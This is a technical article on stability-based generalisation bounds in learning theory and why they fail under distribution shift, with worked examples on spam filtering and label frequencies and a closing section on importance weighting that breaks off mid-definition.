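# Stability-based generalisation bounds under distribution shift

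## What a stability bound guarantees

In statistical learning theory, a stability bound limits the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. It relies on algorithmic stability, which is how little a learning algorithm's output changes when one training example is replaced with another. If no single example has much influence on the model, the two errors should be close. The classical theorems make this precise for new data from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, people often train a model on one distribution, P, and use it on another, Q, and it is then unclear how much of the guarantee still holds. This matters for AI systems because, as the UK AI Security Institute writes in its *Learning Theory* agenda, a shift in the input distribution is one way a model that does well on its training loss can come to act unsafely.

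### Risk, gap and shift

An example z = (x, y) pairs an input x with a label y. A learning algorithm A takes a sample S of n examples and returns a model A_S. The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly a model f does on z, and lies between 0 and some constant M. The standard theory assumes that the examples in S are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same source distribution P. Users judge the trained model on the target distribution Q.

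The risk R_P(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh draw from P, and R_Q(f) is the same for Q. The empirical risk R_S(f) is the average loss of f on the sample. For a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, empirical risk is an ordinary sample average, and it settles near R_P(f) at a rate of 1/√n. A trained model has no such protection, since the algorithm chose it by looking at the very examples that now serve to score it. The generalisation gap, R_P(A_S) − R_S(A_S), measures the resulting optimism. Its place in the error on the target is easy to see:

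R_Q(A_S) = R_S(A_S) + [R_P(A_S) − R_S(A_S)] + [R_Q(A_S) − R_P(A_S)]

A trained model's risk on a new distribution is the sum of its empirical risk, its generalisation gap and a shift term. Anyone with the training data can compute the empirical risk, and a stability bound limits the generalisation gap. The bound does not limit the shift term, which is the difference between the model's risk on the new distribution and its risk on the training distribution. Suppose a spam filter errs on 3% of its training mail and a stability bound caps the gap at two percentage points. Its error on further mail from the same distribution is then at most 5%. If the distribution changes by next year, the filter's error on that year's mail could be 5% or 50% without contradicting the bound.

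The common kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. For example, a model trained to predict journey times from distance and traffic on short city trips might be used for long country ones. Under *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. Flu is more common in January than in July, for instance, but its symptoms are the same. *Concept shift* changes the distribution of labels given the input, as when the same flat sells for more after ten years of rising prices. *Subpopulation shift* changes the proportions of groups that are present in both distributions. This happens when a speech recogniser is trained on recordings of which a tenth come from children,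 then used in a school where most speakers are children. These categories overlap; the school example can also be a covariate shift if a recording reveals the speaker's age.

The density ratio w(z), also called the importance weight, is how many times more likely an example is under Q than under P. If children supply 10% of the recordings under P and 60% under Q, and nothing else changes, then w is 6 on every child's recording and about 0.44 on every adult's. If Q produces examples that P never does, w has no finite value on those examples.

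### Two measures of stability

Uniform stability, written β, is the most that the loss at any point can change when one training example is replaced:

β = sup over S, S′ and z of |ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S′, z)|,

where S and S′ differ in one example. The definition goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, who removed a point instead of replacing it; an algorithm whose loss changes by at most b on removal changes by at most 2b on replacement. The supremum runs over every pair of neighbouring samples and every test point, however odd. No probability distribution appears in it.

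On-average stability is weaker. Draw a sample S from P, draw a fresh example z′ from P as well, and put z′ in the place of the i-th training example to form S⁽ⁱ⁾. Then compare the losses of the two trained models at z′, which only one of them has seen:

E[ℓ(A_S, z′) − ℓ(A_S⁽ⁱ⁾, z′)], averaged over the positions i.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, prove that on-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap. On-average stability never exceeds the uniform stability bound β, so the expected gap is at most β. Uniform stability takes the worst case over test points, while on-average stability takes an average over test points drawn from P. This difference matters under shift because a β that holds at every point also holds at the points that are more likely under Q.

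*Uniform convergence* is an older approach to generalisation than stability. It requires the empirical risk to be close to the risk for every model in a class at once. For a finite class F and losses in [0, 1], Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that, with probability 1 − δ, all the gaps are at most about √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/n). This bound grows with the class, even when the added models are ones the algorithm would never choose. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the example of nearest-neighbour prediction. Its class of possible models is so rich that uniform convergence gives no useful bound, yet the method is very stable because each prediction depends on a few nearby points.

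Uniform stability has its own limitation, which is that β does not depend on the data distribution. Hardt and Recht report an experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, in which random labels replaced the true ones. A standard neural network still reached zero training loss, but its test error rose to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Because β must bound the expected gap on random labels too, it must be about 0.9 or more for this training procedure and a loss that counts errors. The same β applies when the network is trained on the true labels, so the bound is useless there even though the network does well.

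### How algorithms become stable

The cleanest source of stability is a penalty on large parameters. Regularised empirical risk minimisation picks the parameter vector θ that minimises

R_S(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Assume that the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in θ. Let θ and θ′ be the minimisers on two samples that differ in one example, and let d be the distance between θ and θ′. By the Lipschitz condition, the loss at θ differs from the loss at θ′ by at most Ld.

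1. The penalty curves the objective. On the first sample, θ′ therefore scores worse than θ by at least (λ/2)d².
2. The samples share all but one example, and θ′ is the best choice on the second. Its disadvantage on the first can therefore be no more than 2Ld/n.
3. Together these give d ≤ 4L/(λn), and the Lipschitz condition turns a distance between parameters into a difference in loss, β ≤ 4L²/(λn).

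Neither P nor the number of parameters appears in the bound. However, the penalty pulls the solution towards zero and away from the best fit. Hardt and Recht balance stability against fit for models of norm at most B by setting λ = L/(B√n), which makes β of order 1/√n. The often-quoted rate of 1/n applies when λ stays fixed as n grows.

Kernel ridge regression applies the same idea to functions instead of parameter vectors. It chooses a function from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is built from a similarity measure k(x, x′) called the kernel. The functions in this space are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, and limits of such sums. Because |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x), a function's norm limits its values, so penalising the norm keeps predictions from moving far. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ‖f‖². Rakhlin's *Stability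 of Tikhonov Regularization* covers the general method, of which ridge regression is the best-known case, and obtains β of order 1/n. The argument needs a separate bound on the loss because squared error has no Lipschitz constant when predictions can grow without limit.

Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent can be stable with no penalty at all. At step t the method picks a training example at random and moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on that example, scaled by a step size η_t. Imagine two runs, on samples that differ in one example, with the same sequence of random picks. When the pick falls on a shared example, both runs apply the same update rule. For convex losses whose gradients change smoothly, and for small enough steps, that update never drives the runs further apart. They separate only when the pick falls on the example that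 differs, which happens with probability 1/n, and then by at most 2Lη_t. Adding up T steps gives

β ≤ (2L²/n)·(η_1 + … + η_T),

where β is now an average over the random picks. One pass of n steps of size 1/√n yields 2L²/√n, and ten passes yield ten times as much. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reads early stopping in this light, as a cap on the influence that any one example can build up. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, Hardt and Recht note that the approach still works but that the bound is much weaker.

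### The bounds and their current rates

A limit on the expected gap describes an average over many samples. Someone with a single sample wants a statement that holds for it with probability 1 − δ. Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained one from McDiarmid's inequality, which keeps a function of independent variables near its mean if no single variable affects it much. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, write out a version with explicit constants for the replacement of a point:

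R_P(A_S) − R_S(A_S) ≤ β(1 + √(2n ln(1/δ))) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The M term is ordinary sampling noise, which affects every algorithm. The problem is the factor of √n that multiplies β. For n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 1%, the whole right-hand side is about 0.046 when β = 1/n, which is a useful bound. When β = 1/√n, it is about 3, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

Researchers have worked since 2018 to remove that factor, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen review their progress in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (August 2026). Feldman and Vondrák first replaced √n·β with √(βM), and a year later reached a bound linear in β apart from logarithms. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy then restated the problem in terms of sums of weakly interacting functions of independent variables, which left a single factor of log n, and asked whether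 it could be removed. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that it can. Each bound below also has a sampling term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), and constants are omitted.

| Result | Stability term | The same term when β = M/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | √n · β · √log(1/δ) | M · √log(1/δ), which never shrinks |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(βM) · √log(1/δ) | M · n^(−1/4) · √log(1/δ) |
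| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β · log n · log(n/δ) | M · n^(−1/2) · log n · log(n/δ) |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | β · log n · log(1/δ) | M · n^(−1/2) · log n · log(1/δ) |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β · log(1/δ) | M · n^(−1/2) · log(1/δ) |

The progress in stability bounds since 2002 changes little when β is of order 1/n, because the original stability term already shrinks as fast as the sampling noise. It matters when β is closer to 1/√n, as it tends to be for ridge-type methods with a well-chosen λ and for gradient descent with the step sizes above.

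The new proof splits each function in the sum into two parts. One part depends only on the function's own variable, so these parts add up like independent noise. The other part contains the interaction with the other variables and has mean zero conditional on either the function's own variable or all the others. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen first bound the interaction when the variables are random signs, where the key quantity is the expected number of fixed points of a random map. They then extend the bound to arbitrary independent variables by pairing each with an independent copy and letting a random sign choose between the two. The earlier proof worked through a hierarchy of partitions of the sample, one scale at a time, and the log n came from the number of scales.

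Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's theorem settles how the bound scales, but its constants are large enough that the 2002 bound may still be tighter for a small data set. The theorem bounds the p-th moment of the gap by 33pβ + M√(2p/n). By Markov's inequality with p = ln(1/δ), this gives a bound at 99% confidence in which the coefficient of β is about 413 for every n. In the 2002 bound, the coefficient is about 304 at n = 10,000 and does not exceed 413 until n is somewhere above 18,000.

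Could a cleverer proof do away with log(1/δ) as well? Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, shows that it could not, in a paper that also dates from August. For every large enough n, every loss bound M and every β up to M, he constructs a β-uniformly stable learner whose gap reaches a constant fraction of

min{M, βp + M√(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p), for all p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n. With p = log(1/δ) this matches the new upper bound up to constants. Earlier lower bounds had fallen short of this: one held only at constant probability, and the other used functions whose size grew with n, which no learner with a bounded loss could produce.

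Dewasurendra's learner uses random binary features whose number is exponential in n, so occasionally one is heavily skewed in the sample by chance. The learner relies on that feature, which reduces its loss on the training data but not on new data. He acknowledges that this learner is adversarial. Real algorithms may well do better, but showing this requires information beyond β and M, such as curvature or the particular data.

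### Certifying stability on one data set

In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker computed how far a model trained on a particular dataset can move when some of the examples are replaced. They did this instead of deriving β from Lipschitz constants, which gives useless values for even a small neural network. Their tool, Abstract Gradient Training, runs the training procedure on intervals instead of numbers. At every step, the intervals contain all the parameter values that training could have reached if up to k of the n examples had been different. Passing a test point through the final intervals gives a range for its loss, and the width of that range is a proven limit on how much the replacements can change that loss.

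Such a certificate belongs to the observed sample, while the expected gap is an average over all samples that P might have produced. To bridge the two, they compute a smoothed sensitivity: the largest instability over all possible data sets, discounted by a factor e^(−b) for each example in which a data set differs from the observed one. The logarithm of this quantity changes by at most b when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. With probability 1 − δ the expected gap is at most the smoothed sensitivity times

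exp(b√((n/2)·ln(1/δ)) + nb²/8).

At their default of b = 1/√n, and with δ = 5%, the multiplier is about 3.9 for any sample size.

The method requires only that the certified intervals stay bounded, which the computation itself checks. It does not require convexity, smoothness or a known Lipschitz constant. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested it on a toy data set of two interlocking half-moons, on small image classifiers, and on classification heads trained on the outputs of large language models. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other methods that are guaranteed to be valid. However, the intervals widen with depth and training time, and can become too wide to be useful. The main theorem also bounds only the expected gap. They bound the gap of the model actually trained only through the looser 2002-style formula, using certified constants.

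All of these results, including the certificates, assume i.i.d. training data and bound a risk on P. Dependent training data, such as the mixing processes of time-series theory, need other arguments. In the half-moon experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker mapped the instability of the loss over the whole input space and found the worst point far from the data. Their on-average certificate is tighter partly because P almost never produces such points, and the validation examples they use to estimate it also come from P. The tighter certificate therefore doesn't cover a target distribution that puts substantial weight on that far region.

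## Where the proof needs training and test data from one distribution

The proof that β bounds the expected generalisation gap has four lines, and only one of them fails when the test data come from Q instead of P. That line swaps a training example with a test example, which is valid only if both come from the same distribution.

### The swap

Let S = (z_1, …, z_n) be a sample from P and, as in the definition of on-average stability, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with z_i replaced by a fresh draw z_i′ from P.

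1. The model A_S has not seen z_i′, so its expected loss there is its expected risk: E[R_P(A_S)] = E[ℓ(A_S, z_i′)].
2. The expected empirical risk is the average over i of E[ℓ(A_S, z_i)], the loss at an example that the model has seen.
3. Exchange z_i and z_i′. All n + 1 examples are independent draws from P, so training on S and testing on z_i has the same distribution of outcomes as training on S⁽ⁱ⁾ and testing on z_i′. Hence E[ℓ(A_S, z_i)] = E[ℓ(A_S⁽ⁱ⁾, z_i′)].
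4. Subtract. The expected gap is the average over i of E[ℓ(A_S, z_i′) − ℓ(A_S⁽ⁱ⁾, z_i′)]. Both losses are at the same point, and the two training samples differ in one example, so the difference is at most β.

The proof needs identical distributions at the third line. Bousquet and Elisseeff justify this line "by the i.i.d. and the symmetry assumptions", where symmetry means that the order of the examples does not affect the trained model. They need symmetry because they prove the identity for a single position i, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker average over all positions, as above, and so don't need it.

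The four lines bound an expectation. To get a bound that holds with high probability for one sample, let F(S) be the generalisation gap of A_S and replace one example. The source risk changes by at most β. The empirical risk changes by at most β + M/n, since the replaced example's own loss can change by as much as M but counts for only 1/n of the average. F therefore changes by at most c = 2β + M/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives

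F(S) ≤ E[F(S)] + c·√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Adding E[F(S)] ≤ β produces the 2002 bound.

This step needs the examples to be independent, but they need not share a distribution. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality reveals the examples one at a time and tracks the expected value of F given those revealed so far. When the examples are independent, revealing one gives no information about the others, so the expected value changes by at most c. If the examples are dependent, one can determine many of the others, and revealing it can change the expected value by much more.

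### The same proof with test data from Q

If the fresh example z′ comes from Q, the first line still holds with R_Q in place of R_P, and the inequality in the fourth line still holds because uniform stability covers every test point. The third line fails because training on S and testing on z_i involves only examples from P, whereas the exchanged version trains on a sample that contains one example from Q and then tests on that example. For the spam filter, the exchange would put one of next year's messages into this year's training mail and score the filter on that message. That score need not match the filter's error on this year's mail.

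Without the third line, the others prove only that

E[R_Q(A_S)] ≤ E[ℓ(A_S⁽ⁱ⁾, z′)] + β.

The target risk is at most β above the loss on a target example that was in the training set. This bound is of little use, because training a stable algorithm on any one example barely changes the resulting model. A model that does badly on next year's mail will do almost as badly on a single message from next year that was in its training set.

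To reach the empirical risk, the proof has to go through the source risk:

E[R_Q(A_S) − R_S(A_S)] ≤ β + E[R_Q(A_S) − R_P(A_S)].

The swap bounds the gap between training error and source risk, but it leaves the shift term unchanged, and neither n nor β controls that term. Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, find the same split when the mismatch is in the training data. They add artificial examples from a generative model to a training set and test the trained model on real data. Their bound has a stability term, which vanishes as the number of artificial examples grows, and a term for the distance between the artificial and real distributions, which does not.

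An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model f has β = 0, because replacing a training example does not change its output. Its expected generalisation gap is also 0, because f does not depend on the sample. However, the shift term R_Q(f) − R_P(f) can be anything from −M to M. For example, if a spam filter always lets every message through, its error rises from 5% to 95% when the share of spam rises from 5% to 95%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that nothing in the definition of stability favours one kind of model over another.

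### A worked example: predicting a changed frequency

Algorithms that do learn from their data have the same problem. Suppose the data consist of labels with no inputs, and each label is 1 with probability 0.1 under P and 0.5 under Q. The algorithm predicts the mean m of n training labels, and the loss is the squared error (y − m)².

Replacing one label changes the mean from m to m′, a difference of at most 1/n. The loss at a label y then changes by |m − m′|·|2y − m − m′|. The second factor is below 2, so β is below 2/n, which is 0.002 for n = 1,000.

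A label that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the mean m of n such labels has variance p(1 − p)/n. The expected source risk is the sum of these, p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n). The expected empirical risk is lower, p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n), because m is the best constant prediction for its own sample. The expected gap is therefore 2p(1 − p)/n. Under Q, the expected risk is the variance of the new labels, 0.25, plus the squared difference between the two label frequencies, 0.4² = 0.16, plus the variance of m.

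| Quantity | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on β | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Expected empirical risk | 0.08991 | 0.09000 |
| Expected source risk | 0.09009 | 0.09000 |
| Expected generalisation gap | 0.00018 | 0.00000018 |
| Expected target risk | 0.41009 | 0.41000 |

The stability bound holds, since the gap is about a tenth of β. But the target risk, 0.41, is still more than four times the source risk, and a thousand times more data hardly changes it. The lowest possible target risk is 0.25, which comes from predicting the new frequency, 0.5. The remaining 0.16 comes from having learned the old frequency, which the algorithm learns more precisely as n grows.

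Cross-validation on the training data would not reveal the problem. Bousquet and Elisseeff also study the leave-one-out error, which trains on all examples but one, tests on that one, and averages over which example is left out. They show that its expected value equals the expected source risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Here that risk is 0.0901, which accurately estimates the error on P but not the error on Q.

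The proof also needs the training labels to be independent. In the same example, suppose the thousand training labels are copies of a single draw from P. Each label still has distribution P, and β is still below 0.002. But m now equals the copied label, so the empirical risk is 0, while the expected source risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The gap is at least 90 times β, even though there is no shift. The swap fails because replacing one copy with a fresh label can give 999 copies and one different label, a sample the original process could never produce.

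### What uniform stability still guarantees

Part of the theory survives under any Q. Uniform stability holds at every test point, as Hardt and Recht stress, so replacing an example changes the average loss over Q by at most β. The target risk R_Q(A_S), as a function of the sample, therefore meets the condition of McDiarmid's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_Q(A_S) − E[R_Q(A_S)]| ≤ β·√(n ln(2/δ)/2).

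In the example, with δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.086, so at least 95% of training samples lead to a target risk between about 0.32 and 0.50. Stability makes the target risk reproducible, but not necessarily small. In practice, if one trained model does badly on labelled target data, a model trained on a new sample from P will probably do about as badly.

The interval is wide because McDiarmid's inequality uses the largest change that any replacement could cause. Bousquet and Elisseeff also quote an inequality by Steele, which bounds the variance of a function of the sample by half the sum of its average squared changes under replacement. Here it bounds the standard deviation of R_Q(A_S) at about 0.0076, which is very close to the true value. For 95% of samples, R_Q(A_S) is within about 0.015 of its mean.

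This guarantee holds only if Q is fixed before anyone sees the sample and β is valid at the points Q produces. Someone who picks Q afterwards can choose one that favours inputs where the trained model makes mistakes. The usual derivation of β, which *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) also describes, uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For a linear model, that constant grows with the size of the inputs, so a β worked out for short city trips may be too small for long country ones.

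The recent improvements to stability bounds do not help either. They removed the factor of √n from the bound on the generalisation gap, but the bound on the target risk still contains that factor, and in general it must. For example, a model's loss could be the same at every point and equal 1/2 plus β/2 times a sum of n random signs, one determined by each training example (with β small enough to keep the loss between 0 and 1). The generalisation gap is then always zero, because the training and test losses are equal, but the risk on both P and Q varies from one training sample to another by about β√n/2.

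On-average stability under P does not even guarantee that different training samples from P lead to similar target errors. An algorithm might predict 0 at every input P can produce and, at one other input x*, predict 1 if the number of 1s among the training labels is odd and 0 if it is even. Replacing a training example never changes the loss at a point from P, so on-average stability is exactly zero. But if Q always produces x* with the label 1, the target error is 0 for about half of all training samples and 1 for the rest. Uniform stability with a small β rules this algorithm out, because its β is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff's *hypothesis stability*, the average absolute change in loss when one training example is removed, does not rule it out, because it also averages over test points from P.

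The parity rule is artificial, but ordinary methods may have a milder form of the same defect. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) considers linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the algorithm picks the smallest parameter vector that fits the training data exactly. This can work well on new data from P. Katende sketches a proof that, for a non-negligible share of samples, replacing one example still changes some predictions by a fixed amount, along directions that contribute almost nothing to the source risk. He argues that stability therefore cannot explain all good generalisation. Under shift, the same instability harms predictions if Q puts weight on directions that have little weight under P.

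### Why some link between P and Q is unavoidable

No proof can bound the shift term using only the training data and the properties of the algorithm, however stable the algorithm is.

Suppose the inputs under Q fall in a region U where P has no mass, and consider two labellings that agree outside U, but inside U one makes every label 0 and the other makes every label 1. Training data from P are the same under both labellings, so any algorithm returns the same model, or the same distribution over models if it is randomised. At each input in U, a prediction of 0 or 1 is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the target errors under the two labellings add up to 1. For any algorithm and any sample size, the expected target error is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one of the labellings, which is no better than random guessing.

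Both labellings satisfy covariate shift, since in each the label depends on the input in the same way under P and Q. Assuming covariate shift is therefore not enough. Unlabelled inputs from Q do not help either, because their distribution is the same under both labellings. Researchers in domain adaptation, the field that studies learning from one distribution for use on another, have proved impossibility theorems about how much more one would have to assume.

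The argument weakens gradually as the overlap grows. If only a fraction ρ of target inputs fall in U, the average error over the two labellings is at least ρ/2. P also need not avoid U completely. If P puts probability 0.0001 on U, a sample of 1,000 examples misses U about 90% of the time, and the argument then applies unchanged. So if all target inputs fall in U, the average error is still at least 0.45, even though P can produce every one of those inputs.

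Gaps in the overlap also weaken bounds that do include a term for the shift. In *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2025) attribute the looseness of existing bounds to a definition of concept shift that breaks down when P and Q cover different regions. At an input that P never produces, the source data do not determine a label distribution to compare with the one under Q. Chen and Xia propose definitions that remain meaningful without overlap, based on optimal transport, which compares distributions by how much probability must be moved and how far. But the two labellings show that, without further assumptions, source data and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to estimate the concept shift in U.

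### Training dynamics do not settle the matter

In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) shows that we learn no more from watching the whole course of training than from looking at the final model's training loss. He studies grokking, in which a model fits its training data long before it does well on new data, and asks how much the training process determines when the improvement comes.

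His construction is a linear model with two weights and no intercept, trained by gradient descent in continuous time from zero. In one instance, the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. At time t both weights equal 1 − e^(−t), so they rise towards 1 and the training loss falls towards zero. The model classifies new inputs by the sign of its output. At every time t > 0, the output is positive at (1, 1) and negative at (−1, −1). If the correct class is positive at both inputs, the model therefore has accuracy 1 on a test distribution concentrated on (1, 1) and accuracy 0 on one concentrated on (−1, −1).

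The training run is the same in both cases. Amir concludes that no function of the training loss, the size of the parameters, the training gradient and related quantities can determine, in general, when the model will reach a given test accuracy. Uniform stability cannot distinguish the cases either, because β is a property of the algorithm, which is the same in both. The difference between the cases depends on the label at (−1, −1), which no linear model that fits the training data would predict. Assuming that the true rule is linear would exclude that label, but this is the kind of assumption linking P and Q that the argument requires.

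Another part of Amir's result does not depend on labels. At the input (1, −1) the two weights cancel, so the output stays at zero throughout training, however well training goes elsewhere. Amir turns this into a lower bound on the error. Suppose that before training, the model misclassifies a share m of the target distribution Q, each time scoring a wrong class at least γ above the right one, and that training moves the outputs on Q by a mean squared distance D. Correcting one of these mistakes takes a squared movement of at least γ²/2, so training can correct at most a share 2D/γ² of Q, and the final error is at least m − 2D/γ². With m = 0.5, γ = 1 and D = 0.05, for example, it is at least 0.4. Evaluating the bound requires knowing m and D, which both depend on Q.

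### How far existing stability bounds assume one distribution

In a list of open problems in the supplement to *On the Stability and Generalization of Triplet Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) write that, to the best of their knowledge, all existing stability-based bounds assume that training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution. In triplet learning, which is used in face recognition, each loss compares an example with one of the same class and one of a different class. Their proof swaps three training examples for three fresh ones at once, so the loss can change by up to three times the uniform stability constant. This swap again requires the old and new examples to have the same distribution.

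Chen and colleagues name three routes by which other researchers had obtained guarantees under distribution shift:

- *Expansion assumptions.* One kind limits how much more a feature can vary across all domains than across the observed ones. Another requires every small set of examples to have a clearly larger neighbourhood, so that correct labels can spread.
- *Uniform convergence*, applied to a whole family of possible test distributions.
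- *Operator approximation*, which treats kernel methods as operators on a space of functions and studies how well the data approximate them.

They present these as progress made without stability, and call for a comparable stability theory. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2021), who found that, across a wide range of models and shifts, performance on the original distribution correlates strongly with performance on the new one. This correlation is encouraging, but it was observed for particular pairs of P and Q, and the swap proof gives no reason to expect it for other pairs.

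The claim in the triplet-learning paper is too strong as a statement about the whole literature. Earlier work on reweighting had adapted stability to a biased training sample through *distributional stability*, which measures how much a trained model's loss changes when the weights on the training points change. Other researchers had proved stability bounds for dependent data, including mixing processes, in which the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows. Zheng and colleagues, also in 2023, cite three existing stability bounds for data that are not i.i.d., although they doubt that these give useful results for generated data. A narrower version of the claim does hold, because no stability bound can guarantee a small target risk from β, n and the empirical risk alone. Reweighting, for instance, also needs a finite density ratio.

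## Reweighting the training sample

Importance weighting corrects for a shift by multiplying the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(z). Examples that are more common under Q than under P then count for more, and the rest count for less. For any fixed model f,

E_P[w(z)·ℓ(f, z)] = Σ P(z)·(Q(z)/P(z))·ℓ(f, z) = Σ Q(z)·ℓ(f, z) = R_Q(f),

where the sums run over all examples z and become integrals for continuous data. The source probabilities cancel, so a sample from P can estimate a risk on Q. Under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel too, which leaves a ratio of input probabilities that one can estimate without target labels. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the method to Shimodaira's work on covariate shift in 2000.

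### The swap argument with weights

Let R_w(f) be the weighted empirical risk, the average of w(z_i)·ℓ(f, z_i) over the training sample. A trained model depends on that sample, so bounding its target risk again requires swapping one training point for a fresh one. Suppose w is known, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training sample with z_i replaced by z_i′, a fresh draw from P.

1. A_S has not seen z_i′, so the identity above applies to it: E[R_Q(A_S)] = E[w(z_i′)·ℓ(A_S, z_i′)].
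2. Both z_i and z_i′ come from P, so exchanging them is valid: E[w(z_i)·ℓ(A_S, z_i)] = E[w(z_i′)·ℓ(A_S⁽ⁱ⁾, z_i′)].
3. Subtract. The expected difference between R_Q(A_S) and R_w(A_S) is the average over i of E[w(z_i′)·(ℓ(A_S, z_i′) − ℓ(A_S⁽ⁱ⁾, z_i′))]. The difference in losses is at most β, and w has mean 1 under P, so the whole expression is at most β.

The expected target risk is therefore at most β above the expected weighted empirical risk, with no shift term. Without weights, the proof left a term for the loss on a target example that was in the training set, which cannot be estimated from source data alone. The weighted empirical risk has the same expected value as that loss, and anyone who knows w can compute it from the source sample.

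Weights also correct cross-validation for distribution shift. Multiplying each held-out loss by its density ratio gives the leave-one-out error the same expected value as the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The estimate can still be inaccurate in practice. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various importance-weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

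### An example with two inputs

Suppose the input is either 1 or 2. Input 1 has probability 0.8 under P and 0.2 under Q, and input 2 has probability 0.2 under P and 0.8 under Q. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for input 1 and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for input 2. Take a fixed classifier that errs on 5% of examples with input 1 and 30% of examples with input 2. Its source risk is 0.10 and its target risk is 0.25. In a typical sample of 1,000 source examples, it makes 40 errors on input 1 and 60 on input 2. The weighted number of errors is 40 × 0.25 + 60 × 4 = 250, and dividing by 1,000 gives the target risk of 0.25.

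The estimate is noisier than one from 1,000 target examples, because it depends mostly on the 200 examples with input 2. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is n divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so n training examples are equivalent to about 0.31n target examples. This is a rule of thumb, since the true figure depends on how the losses are distributed across inputs. Our classifier makes most of its errors on the heavily weighted input, so the standard error of its estimated risk is 0.030, about the same as with 208 target examples.

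### What large weights cost

Bounds that hold with high probability depend on the largest weight, B. Replacing one training example changes the target risk by at most β. It changes the weighted empirical risk by at most Bβ through the other examples and by at most BM/n through the replaced example's own loss. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(A_S) − R_w(A_S) ≤ β + ((1 + B)β + BM/n)·√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

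Setting B = 1 recovers the 2002 bound. Uniform convergence leads to the same dependence on B. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far the model with the lowest weighted empirical risk is from the best in its class, and both terms of the bound are proportional to B.

The largest weight matters a second time if the algorithm also trains on the weighted losses, because this makes the algorithm itself less stable. Consider a kernel method that minimises R_w(f) + λ‖f‖². Assume that the loss is convex and changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, and let κ² be the largest value of k(x, x). Replacing z_i with z_i′ alters only two terms of the objective, whose weights are w(z_i)/n and w(z_i′)/n. The loss at any point then changes by at most

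L²κ²·(w(z_i) + w(z_i′))/(2λn).

Without weights, the stability bound is L²κ²/(λn). With weights, it can be up to B times as large. In the two-input example, replacing one example of input 2 with another can move the model up to four times as far as it could without weights. For input 1, the limit is a quarter of the limit without weights.

Together the two effects make the bound much looser. For n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 1%, the 2002 bound is about 0.046 with β = 1/n, while the weighted bound is about 0.36 with B = 4 and β = 4/n.

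Weighting increases the bound on the expected gap by less. The third line of the weighted swap multiplies the change in loss by w(z_i′) before averaging, which gives a bound of L²κ²·(1 + E_P[w²])/(2λn) for the kernel method. The two-input example has a mean squared weight of 3.25, so weighting multiplies the bound by about 2.1 instead of 4. The expected gap can stay small even if w is unbounded, as long as its mean square is finite.

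### Estimated weights

In practice w is usually unknown. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, studied how errors in the weights affect the trained model. In their setting all examples come from Q, but the learner sees labels only for a selected part. A bank, for instance, finds out who repays only among the applicants it accepted. If selection depends only on the input, then

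w(x) = Pr[selected] / Pr[selected | x],

and one can estimate both probabilities from a large unlabelled sample of applications.

Their main tool is *distributional stability*. Fix the training examples and let W and W′ be two ways of distributing weight over them. An algorithm is distributionally stable with constant C, for a given distance d between weightings, if

|ℓ(A_W, z) − ℓ(A_W′, z)| ≤ C·d(W, W′) at every point z.

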